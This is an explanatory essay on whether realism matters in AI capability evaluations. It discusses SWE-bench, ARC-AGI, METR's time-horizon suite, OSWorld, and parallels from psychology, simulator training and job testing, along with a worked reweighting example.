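# Task realism in AI capability evaluations: does it matter, or only the features that drive performance?

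## The choice between copying real work and isolating an ability

A capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do, as distinct from what it tends to do. AI developers run these evaluations, as do outside groups such as METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a research organisation that studies how well AI systems handle long technical tasks on their own. Evaluators can copy real work as closely as possible, or they can invent artificial tasks that call on one ability and little else. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks (published tests, usually with a fixed set of tasks) for language models. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, while 28.5% used only constructed tasks.

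### Two tests

SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, comes close to copying real work. For the original *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) started with about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) from 12 popular open-source Python projects on GitHub. They kept accepted changes that resolved a reported bug or feature request (an "issue") and came with tests, which left 2,294 tasks. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented 500 of these tasks, which professional developers had screened for clear descriptions and fair tests.

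The model receives the text of the issue and the project's whole codebase as it stood before the repair. In the original set, the average issue is 195 words long and the average codebase has 438,000 lines. The model returns a patch, which is a file listing the lines to change. The human repair changed about 33 lines on average, so much of the job is finding where to make the change. To score the patch, the evaluator applies it and runs unit tests, which are small programs that check whether a piece of code gives the right result. The model has no access to these tests. Some of them failed on the old code and must now pass. Others passed before and must still pass, to check that the patch didn't break anything else. An issue counts as resolved only if all of these tests pass, and the model's score is the share of issues it resolves.

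One of the 500 tasks concerns kernS, a function in the algebra library SymPy. The task comes from a real user's report that kernS crashed on the text "(2*x)/(x-1)". The hidden test calls kernS on that same text and checks that it returns the right expression.

ARC-AGI (the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus), which François Chollet introduced in 2019, consists entirely of invented problems. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) describes the original and a harder second version. In each problem, the model receives typically two to five example pairs, each showing a small grid of coloured cells and the same grid after an unstated rule has transformed it. The model has to work out the rule and apply it to at least one new grid. In one puzzle, coloured rectangles with holes in them serve as a key, and a shape with the same number of holes as a rectangle takes that rectangle's colour.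 The model must choose the height and width of its answer and fill in every cell. According to ARC Prize's *ARC AGI 2*, the answer counts as a solution only if every cell is correct.

Solving the puzzles requires counting, some basic geometry and the idea that objects persist, but no language or facts about the world. Each puzzle is unique, so memorizing others should not help. Chollet and colleagues had 407 members of the public attempt candidate puzzles for the second version, and found no clear relation between performance and occupation, technical experience or mathematical background. This supports the claim that the puzzles do not draw on professional knowledge, but it does not show whether people or models that solve them well are also good at anything an employer would pay for.

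### What people do with the scores

The maintainers of SymPy fixed kernS long ago, so a model's success in fixing it again is useful only as evidence about other tasks. A task suite is the set of tasks whose results an evaluator combines into one score, and the target work is the real work that the evaluator wants to learn about from that score. METR's 2025 suite, for example, had 170 tasks, from picking out the shell script among four file names (three seconds for a person) to speeding up a program that tests trading strategies (eight hours). METR's target work includes AI research because its biggest concern is AI systems that take over most of the labour of improving AI, which could make progress very fast. David Rein, a METR researcher, gives this reason in AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, a January 2026 podcast episode hosted by Daniel Filan.

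One use of such scores is forecasting, and METR bases its forecasts on human baselines, which measure how people perform on the same tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) used more than 800 timed attempts by skilled professionals, 2,529 hours in all. It rated most tasks by the geometric mean of the successful people's times, an average that one very slow person can't dominate. The choice of people matters a good deal. On a small set of repairs to METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. A task that is slow for people also isn't necessarily hard for a machine. On AXRP, Rein gave the example of multiplying ten-digit numbers, which would have looked very hard to automate in the 1940s based on what human calculators cost.

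From the baselines Kwa and colleagues compute a time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, at which a system succeeds half the time. They fit this curve to each system's successes and failures:

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big)$$

Here *p* is the system's chance of success at a task and *t* is the time the task takes people. The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability, and zero into one half. The bracket is zero when *t* equals *h*, so *h*, the time horizon, is the task length at which the system has a 50% chance of success. β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. For o3, an OpenAI model of 2025, *h* was around 110 minutes. At a success rate of 80% instead of 50%, the horizons were four to six times shorter.

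The horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. (In September 2025, Rein guessed with low confidence that four months fitted the newer models better.) Kwa and colleagues extrapolated the seven-month trend and projected that models would reach tasks of one working month between mid-2028 and mid-2031. This projection assumes that the trend will continue and that results on the task suite carry over to real software work, and they state the second assumption as an explicit "if". In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) refitted the data without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, and found that it hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

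Scores also inform decisions about whether to release a system and with what safeguards. In 2024 OpenAI used SWE-bench as one of several measures of "Medium" risk from model autonomy under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for tracking dangerous capabilities. Using the benchmark this way means inferring how well a model can work autonomously in general from its repairs in a dozen Python projects, and OpenAI acknowledged that the benchmark covers only a narrow part of that risk level.

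A low score is reassuring only if the evaluators tried hard to get a high one. That effort includes building a good harness, the software that gives a model its tools, memory and instructions during a test. GPT-4 solved 2.7% of SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 easier tasks from SWE-bench, with an early harness that only retrieved text for it, and 28.3% with a better harness, CodeR. Such gaps persist. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, on the interactive successor to ARC's grid puzzles, the model scored 99.9% with a harness that preserves its reasoning between requests and 62.7% without it.

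Elicitation is the wider effort to get a system's best performance, using prompts, computing budget and repeated attempts as well as the harness. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* considers repeated attempts by a system that succeeds 75% of the time. If the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding three times running is 0.75³, about 42%, and its chance of succeeding at least once in three is 1 − 0.25³, about 98%. An evaluator worried about misuse might care about the 98%, since an attacker can try again, while a company serving customers would look at the 42%.

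Diagnosing failures is a more modest use than either of these. Kwa and colleagues read through 31 failed runs by a version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1, a later OpenAI model. GPT-4 kept repeating an action that did not work in 12 of its runs, compared with 2 for o1, while o1 gave up too early in 16, compared with 8 for GPT-4. o1's failures came on harder tasks, so the counts are not quite comparable. A developer who tries to stop a model from giving up early is assuming that it also does so outside the suite. Anthropic advises teams that build AI products to start with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from failures that have already happened, which makes that assumption safer.

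Validity is the degree to which evidence supports the conclusion someone draws from a score. That conclusion is often about a construct, the ability or quality behind the performance. Bean and colleagues use the benchmark GSM8K as an example. Its construct is multi-step mathematical reasoning, its tasks are grade-school word problems, and its scoring rule is an exact match with the right answer. They also show that validity can fail even when the marking is correct. A mathematics exam that forbids calculators uses numbers that are easy to handle on paper, so a model's score on it may be accurate but still be a poor guide to how well the model performs with large numbers.

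### The trade-off

On AXRP, Filan describes two ways to measure AI systems. An evaluator can reduce a task to its simplest form, so that it is clear what the task involves, or look for tasks that feel like real work. He offers ARC-AGI as something close to the first. Rein agrees that there is a trade-off. Simple, systematic tasks that probe one skill give a fine-grained understanding. Real tasks, such as those in SWE-bench, make success or failure easy to interpret, because the model either did or did not do something whose practical use is already clear. This assumes that the unit tests are fair, which for some tasks they are not.

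Testing an ability in isolation gives a finer-grained understanding of why a model fails. Some ARC-AGI-2 puzzles combine several rules. Others apply a single rule step by step, or include a cue in the grid that determines how the rule works. If a model can apply one rule but fails when there are two, the designer has a fair idea of what went wrong. A model that fails to fix an issue in SymPy may have misread the issue, looked in the wrong file, or found the right line and changed it incorrectly, but its score is the same in each case.

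An evaluator can partly avoid this trade-off by taking a real task and removing parts of it. Jimenez and colleagues did this with models from 2023. Claude 2 resolved just under 2% of the issues when a search program chose which files to show it, and 4.8% when it saw the files that the human fix had changed. It resolved 5.9% when those files were cut down to the code around the changed lines. Finding the right code was therefore part of the difficulty, but the model still failed on about 94% of the issues when it was shown where to work.

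Filan's own example of an unrealistic task is a METR task in which the model must find a collision in a modified version of MD5, an old and well-known hash function. A hash function turns any input into a short string of fixed length, and a collision is a pair of different inputs that give the same string. Filan fairly remarks that this is "not very similar to doing AI research", but the two may require some of the same abilities. Rein says the solver has to know which published attacks are relevant, understand the algorithm well, and then adapt an attack to the modified version. He thinks the task depends more on expertise than on a long series of actions, and he recalls that METR estimated how long it would take a person instead of timing anyone.

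Rein leans towards realism, with some hesitation. He suggests that neural networks are inconsistent yet often capable of impressive things, so there may be no crisp account of their skills, in which case evaluators must add up results on tasks that bear on their decisions. Filan offers an analogy from *Inventing Temperature*, a book about how scientists came to agree on a thermometer scale. They wanted to use boiling water as a fixed point, but its temperature varied with how hard it boiled. One scientist tried to isolate true boiling by removing air bubbles and rough surfaces, and ended up with water far above 100 °C that did not boil. The temperature of steam turned out to be much steadier, because ordinary air is full of dust for it to condense on. If AI capabilities are similar, an evaluator who simplifies a task to isolate one ability may lose the regularity that made it worth measuring.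 Filan offers the analogy tentatively, allowing that he may just have liked the book, and steam is weak evidence about neural networks. Still, METR's varied tasks did produce a much smoother trend than Rein had expected.

Elsewhere in the conversation, Rein gives a simpler reason for using tasks found in the wild. They give more confidence that a suite represents real work, which he says matters while nobody fully understands when and why AI systems succeed or fail. How much of the case for realism would remain if somebody did understand this?

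One view is that realism has value of its own. On this view, a test task's likeness to the target work is itself a reason to trust the result, and no list of the task's properties can replace it. The opposing view is that realism is only a way of getting performance-driving features into the test. These are properties of a task that change how likely a given system is to succeed at it, such as the amount of code the system has to search. Copies of real work include these features, even those that nobody has identified, but an artificial task with the same features would do just as well.

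The two positions differ on how to interpret a model's success on the MD5 task. If realism has value of its own, there is reason to discount that success because AI researchers do not normally look for hash collisions. If only the features that drive performance matter, researchers' usual work is irrelevant, and evaluators need to find out whether adapting a published attack is hard for a model in the same way as adapting a published training method.

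## What it means for a task to be realistic

Filan called the MD5 task unrealistic because AI researchers do not normally look for hash collisions. Someone else might call a SWE-bench task unrealistic because a maintainer would want more than passing unit tests before accepting a patch. Both complaints use the same word, but they are about different things. Realism is a test task's likeness to the target work, and that likeness can lie in the task's origin, its appearance, the mix of tasks around it, the way evaluators score it, or the setting in which the system works. (The word also has an unrelated meaning. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, use "realism" for the belief that a single real trait, intelligence, lies behind success on many tasks.)

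### Five ways to resemble the target work

A task has a realistic origin if it comes from work that somebody did. The SymPy repair qualifies, since a real user reported the crash in kernS. It would still qualify if an evaluator showed the model four lines of the old code and asked, as a multiple-choice question, which one caused the crash. That question would not look like a programmer's job, and no employer would judge a programmer by it.

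Appearance is whether the instructions, files and tools look like those of the job. Invented material can look realistic too. Kopka, Napierala and colleagues (2024), in *The RepVig framework for designing use-case specific representative vignettes*, discuss 45 patient descriptions that clinicians wrote for a 2015 study, partly from textbooks. Researchers have since used them to test apps that help people decide whether to see a doctor. One describes a 67-year-old woman with "worsening dyspnea" and a "100-pack-year history of smoking", and could pass for part of a hospital file. But the people who use these apps don't write like that, so the description looks realistic as a test of a clinician's work but not as a test of advising the public.

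A suite has a realistic mix of tasks if each kind makes up the same share of the suite as of the target work. Kopka and colleagues set quotas for their 45 cases based on the symptoms that people enter into one symptom-checker app, which gave them five gynaecological complaints and one headache. Filling the same quotas with invented patients described in textbook prose would produce an equally realistic mix.

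Scoring is realistic if the evaluator judges the result as an employer or customer would. When METR tested models on five issues from its own code, the code's maintainers graded the solutions as they would review a colleague's changes. A solution got 1 if they could merge it as it was, 0.75 if it had only trivial flaws, 0.25 if it needed minor changes first, and 0 if it needed a fundamental rewrite. They could grade the answer to a made-up puzzle the same way.

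The scoring rule can change a result a lot. OSWorld 2.0 has 108 long tasks in desktop and web applications, with an average of 27 checkpoints per task. According to Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0*, Claude Opus 5 passed every checkpoint on 44% of the tasks, while its average partial score was 78%. An employer who can easily finish the job might care about the 78%, but one who would have to go through every step to find the mistake would care about the 44%.

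The setting is everything around the task: what the worker already knows about the project, the colleagues or rivals, the consequences of a mistake, and whatever changes during the work. A chess tournament has a rival, a clock and irreversible moves. If an evaluator's target work is negotiating contracts, chess resembles it in those parts of the setting but in few other ways.

Background knowledge alone can make a large difference to performance on a task. One of METR's five issues has only a title and a single sentence, which states that "the hierarchical bootstrapping does not reweight runs" (bootstrapping is a way of estimating uncertainty by resampling data). Kwa and colleagues report that a maintainer resolved it in 20 minutes, while an outside contractor took 113 minutes and scored 0.25.

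### What psychologists made of the question

In the 1890s Edward Thorndike put hungry cats in boxes that they could open by pushing a latch, and timed their escapes. Wesley Mills objected that cats in small enclosures could not act naturally. Thorndike replied that Mills "simply names them unnatural" without saying what was wrong with the boxes. Holleman, Hooge and colleagues retell this dispute in *The ‘Real-World Approach’ and Its Problems* (2020) because they think psychologists are still having it.

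Egon Brunswik made a more exact complaint in the mid-twentieth century. *Keep it real*, a paper on experimental control in cognitive neuroscience, describes it as a charge of double standards, because psychologists sampled people to generalise to a population but picked the tasks by hand. Brunswik's remedy was "representative design", in which the researcher first specifies the situations that the conclusion is about and then samples from them. A good sample preserves how often each kind of situation occurs and which features tend to occur together. In an example from Kopka and colleagues, chest pain with shortness of breath most likely means a heart attack in an 85-year-old and a panic attack in a 20-year-old. Varying age and diagnosis independently would remove that relationship from the sample.

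Kopka and colleagues applied representative design to AI systems. They drew their cases from a Reddit forum where people describe symptoms to volunteer physicians, and two licensed physicians decided the right advice for each: emergency care, non-emergency care or self-care. Five language models from 2023, including GPT-4, gave the right advice in 67.6% of these cases and in 57.8% of the clinicians' cases. The models' ranking also differed between the two sets, with Llama 2 moving from last place to second and Claude 2 from third to last. Kopka and colleagues say they cannot tell from their design which difference between the sets caused these changes.

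The published accuracies are consistent with a clinicians' set of 15 cases at each level of urgency, and a patients' set of about 2 emergencies, 30 non-emergencies and 13 cases for self-care. The language models did well on non-emergencies in both sets (88% and 95%), and the patients' set has twice as many of them. Reweighting the clinicians' cases to match the patients' proportions raises the models' score on them from 57.8% to about 67%, so the mix of cases alone can explain nearly all of the models' gain. Twelve symptom apps gained more, from 48.9% to 67.8%, but the same reweighting raises their score only to about 52%. Most of their gain must come from something else, perhaps the wording of the cases, or changes in the apps since the earlier study that supplied the results on the clinicians' cases.

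Brunswik also coined the term "ecological validity" for a narrower idea, the correlation between a cue and the thing it indicates, such as how closely wrinkles track a person's age. Later psychologists used the term for an experiment's likeness to the real world, conflating it with representative design. Holleman and colleagues find that researchers rarely say which definition they are using. They agree with an earlier critic, Kenneth Hammond, that nobody has specified the properties of the "real world", so we can't tell whether a result generalises to it. "Real-world software engineering" has the same problem unless the evaluator specifies whose work it is, on what kind of code and with how much help.

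The social psychologists Elliot Aronson and Merrill Carlsmith made a different distinction in 1968. An experiment has mundane realism if its events resemble those of ordinary life, and experimental realism if participants become involved in it and take it seriously. Mundane realism is close to appearance, but experimental realism concerns the effect on participants, which a researcher can't establish just by looking at the materials. Similarly, Urie Bronfenbrenner defined ecological validity by whether the environment, as the subjects experience it, has the properties the investigator supposes it has. By this definition, an unfamiliar laboratory is a good place to study how children react to a strange situation, but not how they behave at home.

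### Lifelike and cheap simulators

What counts as realistic also affects how much buyers spend on training simulators. Hays (1980), in *Simulator Fidelity*, reviewed the literature for the US Army and found so many meanings of "fidelity" that he proposed keeping only two. Physical fidelity is how closely a simulator looks and feels like the real equipment, which a driving simulator can achieve with a real car's cab, steering wheel and speedometer. Functional fidelity is how closely it reproduces what the trainee can perceive and do, which for driving includes a sense of motion and a moving view of the road. Hays warned that a simulator may not be worth its cost if it copies the equipment more closely than the training requires. Some departures from reality are useful, because a simulator can produce malfunctions and emergencies that a trainee would rarely meet on the real machine, which is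 a deliberately unrealistic mix in the terms used above.

A simulator can have the second kind of fidelity with almost none of the first. *Using clinical simulation to study how to improve quality and safety* gives the example of chicken breast, which teachers have used for practice in reaching a blood vessel using ultrasound. Chicken breast looks nothing like a patient, but it responds to ultrasound in a similar way.

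*The minimal relationship between simulation fidelity and transfer of learning* (Norman, Dore and Grierson, 2012) reviewed 24 studies that compared cheap simulators with lifelike ones, which can cost close to six figures. The studies covered listening to body sounds, surgical techniques, and managing crises such as cardiac resuscitation. Both kinds of simulator were better than no training. The average difference between them was only 1% to 2%, and nearly all the studies found no significant advantage for the lifelike ones. A single study of this kind doesn't settle much, since it can be as small as the intubation training trial described in *Improving Patient Safety through Simulation Training in Anesthesiology*, which had 14 people in each group. But if lifelike simulators had a large advantage, 24 studies together should have shown it.

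Hamstra, Brydges and colleagues (2014), in *Reconsidering fidelity in simulation-based training*, recommended that medical educators replace the term "fidelity" with "physical resemblance" and "functional task alignment", and give more attention to the alignment.

This is good evidence that appearance can matter very little, but it is weaker evidence about AI tests, since the studies measured how much people learned and an evaluator wants to know how well a score predicts later performance. The teachers who made the cheap simulators also presumably already knew what the skill depends on, which varies from skill to skill. According to *Simulation-based procedure training (SBPT) in rarely performed procedures*, a banana skin may be enough for a beginner learning to stitch, while practising a difficult conversation calls for an actor or a trained stand-in for the patient.

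The evidence on setting is thinner. *Authentic roles matter* reports that anaesthetists and intensive-care nurses who trained on simulated cases in their own workplace said this helped them apply the training in their work. An earlier study of obstetricians, nurses and midwives found less of a preference between training in the workplace and training elsewhere. Both studies rely on interviews, so they record what staff thought of the training, which may differ from how it affected their performance.

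### METR's software suite

HCAST supplies 97 of the 170 tasks in METR's suite. Kwa and colleagues describe most of these tasks as "designed to be realistic", so that doing well requires skills they expect to be economically useful. An artificial task could also require such skills. The tasks vary a good deal in how much they look like a programmer's work, from fixing a subtle bug in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, to creating a five-by-five crossword puzzle.

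The mix of tasks also isn't based on how often programmers do each kind of work. A model can solve every HCAST task by editing text through a command line, and few tasks involve images, because the models of the time were better at text. Kwa and colleagues also reduce the weight of tasks that come from a large family of similar ones, so that four crossword tasks count as much as two unrelated tasks. This keeps one family from dominating the score, but the weights don't reflect how often each kind of task comes up at work.

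METR itself lists five differences between its whole suite and real work:

- A program scores every task. This puts constraints on the form of the answer, which tends to make tasks less open-ended and to leave less need for judgement.
- No task involves other agents, so the system never has to coordinate with anyone or compete with a rival.
- Few HCAST tasks call for careful use of a limited resource.
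- Very few tasks punish a single mistake, apart from the mistake of submitting an answer too early.
- The environment usually stays as it is unless the system changes it.

Automatic scoring concerns how the tasks are scored, and the other four differences concern their setting. None changes how a task looks, so someone who skimmed the task descriptions could easily miss them all. METR separately mentions that the tasks also require much less context, meaning knowledge of a larger project, than the average task in the middle of one. Kwa and colleagues say that the first five differences make it uncertain whether the rapid progress on the suite will carry over to real work, and they included these differences in a "messiness" score to estimate their effect.

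Evaluators have practical reasons for some of these choices. If one slip could ruin an eight-hour task, METR would have to pay for many more human attempts to get a successful one. A changing environment can also break the scoring. The original OSWorld is a set of 361 mostly short computer tasks. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, reviewed it and found that about 10% of the tasks rely on live internet data. One task is to find the cheapest hotel in New York for the next weekend. Its scoring program looks for elements at exact positions in the code of TripAdvisor's page, so if the page were redesigned, a model could find the right hotel and still fail. OSWorld 2.0 uses 31 self-hosted websites, which its designers can keep unchanged.

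### Hard cases

SWE-bench Verified consists of real issues that evaluators chose partly for their unit tests and clear descriptions. Writing a good test requires knowing exactly what the correct behaviour is, which is hard when the issue is a complaint that a settings page is confusing or a request from someone who isn't sure what they want. So although every task has a realistic origin, the suite over-represents work with a clear goal. That matters a great deal to METR, whose target work includes AI research, but not to a company that only wants to hand over well-specified bugs. METR did not filter its own five issues this way, so maintainers had to mark every solution by hand, and the sample was very small.

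Suppose an evaluator invents a shipping company whose booking system fails on a Friday evening. The model has a small computing budget. Two employees, played by people, give it conflicting accounts of what happened. New orders keep arriving while it works, and one wrong command would permanently delete the old ones. An experienced engineer judges the outcome. This task has no realistic origin, and a single emergency can't have a realistic mix. Yet it has all the features that METR lists as mostly missing from its own tasks, and it is closer to an engineer's job in setting and scoring than the SymPy repair is.

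The scenario contains only the difficulties its inventor thought of, which is a better reason to be cautious about a model's success here than the fact that the company does not exist. A real failure might be caused by an undocumented program that a former employee left running, and few people would think to include that. Basing a task on real work gives some protection against this kind of omission, but only if the evaluators keep the oddities when they turn the work into a test.

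The last case is a task in real software that a model can solve without using the software as a person would. In OSWorld, the model works on a computer running Ubuntu Linux with ordinary applications. In one task, the model must fill each blank cell in an open spreadsheet with the value from the cell above it. Most people would do this with the mouse and menus. A model can write a short Python script instead without losing points, because the scoring program checks only the final state of the machine.

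Epoch AI estimates that about 15% of OSWorld's tasks need only a terminal, and that in another 30% scripts and typed commands can replace much of the clicking. One of its researchers classified every task by inspection and another checked a random sample, so the figures estimate how many tasks allow these methods, not how often models use them. In one case where a model did, Claude Sonnet 4 had to collect contact details from several documents into a table and installed two Python packages for handling data and spreadsheets.

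Whether this counts against the task depends on what the evaluator wants to measure. If the target work is office chores, the script is a perfectly good solution, because a customer who wants the cells filled has no reason to care how it was done. If the target is skill with a graphical interface, the test fails Bronfenbrenner's definition, because the model can easily bypass the interface that the investigator assumes it is using. The evaluator can't see this problem from the task's appearance, since the applications are genuine and the requests are ordinary.

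A high score also does not show which skills a model used. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) lists Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% among models that have no separate channel for running code. But Epoch AI saw models without such a channel install Python packages. An evaluator who wanted to measure skill with menus and buttons might learn more from an invented program that scripts cannot control, even if nobody would use that program at work.

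## The argument that only performance-driving features matter

On the view that realism is only a means to an end, an evaluator loses nothing by replacing a genuine spreadsheet with an invented program, as long as the test has the right performance-driving features. The argument for this view has four premises:

1. A system's chance of success at a task depends on a set of task features, F. These might include how long the task takes a person, how clear its goal is and how much code the system has to search.
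2. Among tasks with the same F, origin and appearance make no difference. In symbols, P(success | F, realism) = P(success | F), where the vertical bar means "given".
3. Evaluators can name the features in F and measure them.
4. Artificial tasks can cover the values and combinations of these features that occur in the target work.

If all four are true, an evaluator can work out a system's success rate on the target work without giving it any of that work:

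$$P_{\text{work}}(\text{success}) = \sum_f P(\text{success} \mid f)\; P_{\text{work}}(f)$$

Here *f* is one combination of features, such as a clear goal, a small codebase and two hours of skilled-human time. Evaluators measure the success rate for each combination on the artificial suite and use a survey of the target work to find the share of real tasks that have it. They then multiply the two and add up the results. So evaluators still have to know what real work consists of, but they can learn that by studying people's jobs, without turning those jobs into tests.

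The second premise is that F is sufficient, meaning that nothing else about a task helps predict success once the evaluator knows F. That is a strong claim about a short list of features. If the time a skilled human needs were sufficient by itself, a model would be as likely to finish a two-hour crossword as a two-hour repair to PyTorch, and METR could build its suite from either kind of task.

Medical researchers have a similar problem when they apply a trial's results to a population with a different mix of ages. Judea Pearl, in *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (2012), describes "transport formulae" for such cases. Each one specifies what to take from the experiment, what to take from observing the new population, and how to combine them. The sum above has the same form as the simplest of these formulae.

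Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, complain that researchers usually list "threats", or things that could go wrong when a result is applied elsewhere, and rarely state the assumptions under which the result would carry over. They think this is partly because listing threats looks prudent, while stating an assumption invites criticism. The five differences METR lists between its suite and real work are threats in this sense. The four premises are assumptions, and writing them down makes it easier to see which is false in a given case.

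Pearl's work also shows why an evaluator can't reweight by just any property that correlates with success. Suppose the fuzzy tasks in a suite (those with an unclear goal or a result that is hard to check) tend to have short descriptions, so the model does badly on tasks with short descriptions. At one company, staff write short descriptions for everything, including clear tasks. An evaluator who reweighted by length would predict too low a success rate for this company, though its work is no harder than anyone else's. One of Pearl's examples has the same structure, with two populations that have the same age distribution but differ in how a measured trait depends on age.

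### A worked example

Suppose an evaluator lists only one feature, whether a task is clear or fuzzy. All the figures here are invented.

| Kind of task | Share of suite | Share of real work | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 90% | 40% | 80% |
| Fuzzy | 10% | 60% | 30% |

The suite's score is 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 30% = 75%. Weighting the same success rates by the proportions in real work gives 0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 30% = 50%, so the raw score is 25 points too high as a forecast. The error would be the same even if every task in the suite were an exact copy of a real one, because the suite would still contain too many clear tasks. Invented tasks with the same two success rates would give the correct forecast after reweighting.

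Reweighting makes the estimate less precise, though. If the suite had 170 tasks, like METR's, only 17 would be fuzzy, and the forecast for 60% of the real work would depend on them. The 95% margin of error would be about ±6 points for the original 75% and ±13 points for the reweighted 50%.

Now suppose that in half of the real tasks of each kind, the model has to get a missing fact from a colleague, which halves its chance of success. The evaluator did not list this feature, and no task in the suite has it. The model then succeeds on 80% of the clear real tasks without the feature and 40% of those with it, or 60% on average. For fuzzy tasks, the average is 22.5%. The true success rate on real work is 0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 22.5% = 37.5%, half the suite's score.

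The evaluator could not discover this by analysing the suite's results, but could by testing the model on some real tasks. The model would succeed at 80% of the clear tasks in the suite but only 60% of the clear tasks at work. A task's origin would then predict success among tasks with the same listed features, which contradicts the second premise.

A defender can reply that the missing fact belongs in F, and that origin makes no difference once it is there. That is true, but it makes the third premise harder to satisfy. If F lists nearly everything about a task, nothing else matters, but nobody could measure it all. Shortening the list makes it more likely to leave something out. The argument works only if one list is both sufficient and short enough to use.

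A suite can fail to cover every feature even when the list of features is complete. If it had no fuzzy tasks, the evaluator would know only that success on real work lies between 32% and 92%, even without the missing-fact problem, because the model might fail or pass everything in the untested 60%. Combinations are harder to cover than single features. METR's messiness score counts 16 properties, each present or absent, which can combine in 65,536 ways, far more than the number of tasks in any suite. Evaluators therefore have to assume something about how features combine, for instance that each one reduces the odds of success by a fixed factor, regardless of the others. That assumption would be wrong if a model could cope with either an unclear goal or an absent colleague, but had no way to find out what to do when it faced both.

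Filan raises a related worry on AXRP. If an AI system needs five skills to improve itself, having four is hugely different from having all five, so it matters a lot whether a suite covers everything. Rein thinks this is a legitimate concern. He hopes a diverse set of tasks covers enough of the necessary skills for results to correlate with performance on whatever the suite leaves out.

### The defence of artificial experiments

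Psychologists have long had to defend experiments that look nothing like ordinary life. Douglas Mook's "In Defense of External Invalidity" (1983) argues that critics often misunderstand the purpose of such experiments. Many experimenters create special conditions to test what a theory implies should happen under them, rather than to predict what happens in the real world. An artificial result can also show that something is possible, even if it is rare. Mook adds that when experimenters do generalise, an artificial setting can strengthen their conclusion.

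Chow (1987), in *Science, Ecological Validity and Experimentation*, thinks Mook may have conceded too much, because evidence can be more useful when it doesn't resemble what it helps explain. Suppose someone finds a wet freeway and wonders whether it rained or somebody washed the road. Wet leaves at the top of a ten-metre tree are better evidence of rain than wet streets in a nearby town. The streets look more like the freeway, but somebody might have washed them too.

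Similarly, a model that fails to fix a bug may have looked in the wrong file, or it may have found the right file but been unable to repair the code. Showing it the right file, as Jimenez and colleagues did with Claude 2, separates these explanations, while testing it on more bugs of the same kind may not. However, an employer who already knew which files to change would need less help.

Berkowitz and Donnerstein (1982), in *External validity is more than skin deep*, make a claim closer to the second premise. They argue that whether a laboratory result holds outside the laboratory depends on the meaning participants give to the setting and to their own actions, not on how closely the setting resembles everyday life. Their main example is research on aggression, including the "weapons effect", the idea that the presence of a weapon makes people more aggressive. On their view, someone who presses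 a button believing it will hurt a stranger is acting aggressively, even if people don't press such buttons in everyday life.

These are good reasons to use invented tasks to test whether fuzziness lowers a model's success rate, but much weaker reasons to believe the 50% in the worked example. Berkowitz and Donnerstein were defending experiments that test causal hypotheses. They say the purpose of experiments is not to make population estimates, and they allow that ecological validity may help with such estimates. An evaluator who calculates a success rate for real work is making a population estimate.

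Calder, Phillips and Tybout (1983), in *Beyond External Validity*, similarly argue that external validity matters less than other kinds of validity when the aim is to test a theory, and treat it as a question about applying research. Evaluators usually do want to apply their results. Berkowitz and Donnerstein themselves say that whether a laboratory finding generalises is an empirical question. Mitchell (2012) describes one common way to answer it, a field study that checks whether the causal relations found in the laboratory also hold outside it. For AI systems, that means testing them on at least some real work.

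### Signs and samples

Employers face a similar choice when they test job applicants, because they can test general abilities or have applicants do part of the job. Cronbach and Meehl (1955) credit Florence Goodenough with the distinction between tests as "signs" and tests as "samples". An intelligence test is a sign, because it indicates a trait that should help at work. Having a mechanic repair a gearbox is a sample of the work. In 1968 Paul Wernimont and John Campbell argued for samples, on the principle that past performance is the best predictor of future performance.

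*Work Samples as Measures of Performance* (Smith, 1991) describes a 1972 study by Campion in which maintenance mechanics at a food company did four practical tasks, including installing a motor and repairing a gearbox. Their scores on these tasks correlated with their supervisors' ratings of their work. Their scores on several written tests, including one on mechanical comprehension, had no statistically significant correlation with the ratings.

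Pooled results are less favourable to work samples. Hunter and Hunter (1984) found that, when employers were selecting people by how well they could already do the job, the average correlation with job performance was 0.54 for work samples and 0.53 for ability tests. For entry-level jobs, ability tests predicted performance better than a trial period in the job did (0.53 against 0.44). Another review from the same year, which used only studies from two journals, found that work samples predicted performance better than ability tests. Smith suggests that the results differ because much unpublished data was included by Hunter and Hunter.

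On Hunter and Hunter's figures, a test can predict job performance without resembling the job, as the second premise would lead us to expect. But a correlation of 0.53 accounts for only about 28% of the variation in performance, so an ability score is far from sufficient, even allowing for errors in how employers measured performance. Correlations also measure how well a test ranks applicants, while the weighted sum is meant to give a success rate. And ability tests may work better for people than for machines. On AXRP in September 2025, Rein described models that could answer Mathematical Olympiad questions yet often failed at errands slightly harder than booking a flight. Such errands have probably become easier for models since, but a person's score on hard mathematics would have been a better guide than a model's to whether they could run an errand.

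One study casts doubt on relying only on a task's resemblance to the job. In 1971 Inskeep tested sewing machine operators on three tasks modelled on shirt-making, one of which was sewing along a set pattern on a production machine geared to run more slowly. Their scores had almost no correlation with their piece-rate earnings (−0.02, −0.06 and −0.08). Smith finds this surprising, because the tasks were almost identical to parts of the job, and suggests that earnings may have been a poor measure of performance.

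Smith also discusses why work samples often predict job performance well. One hypothesis is that abilities interact, so adding separate scores for dexterity and reasoning misses how they combine when a job needs both at once. Another is that a work sample brings out the habits people use at work. Neither hypothesis implies that likeness to the job has value of its own, since interactions and habits are further causes of success. But an employer can use a work sample without knowing about these causes in advance.

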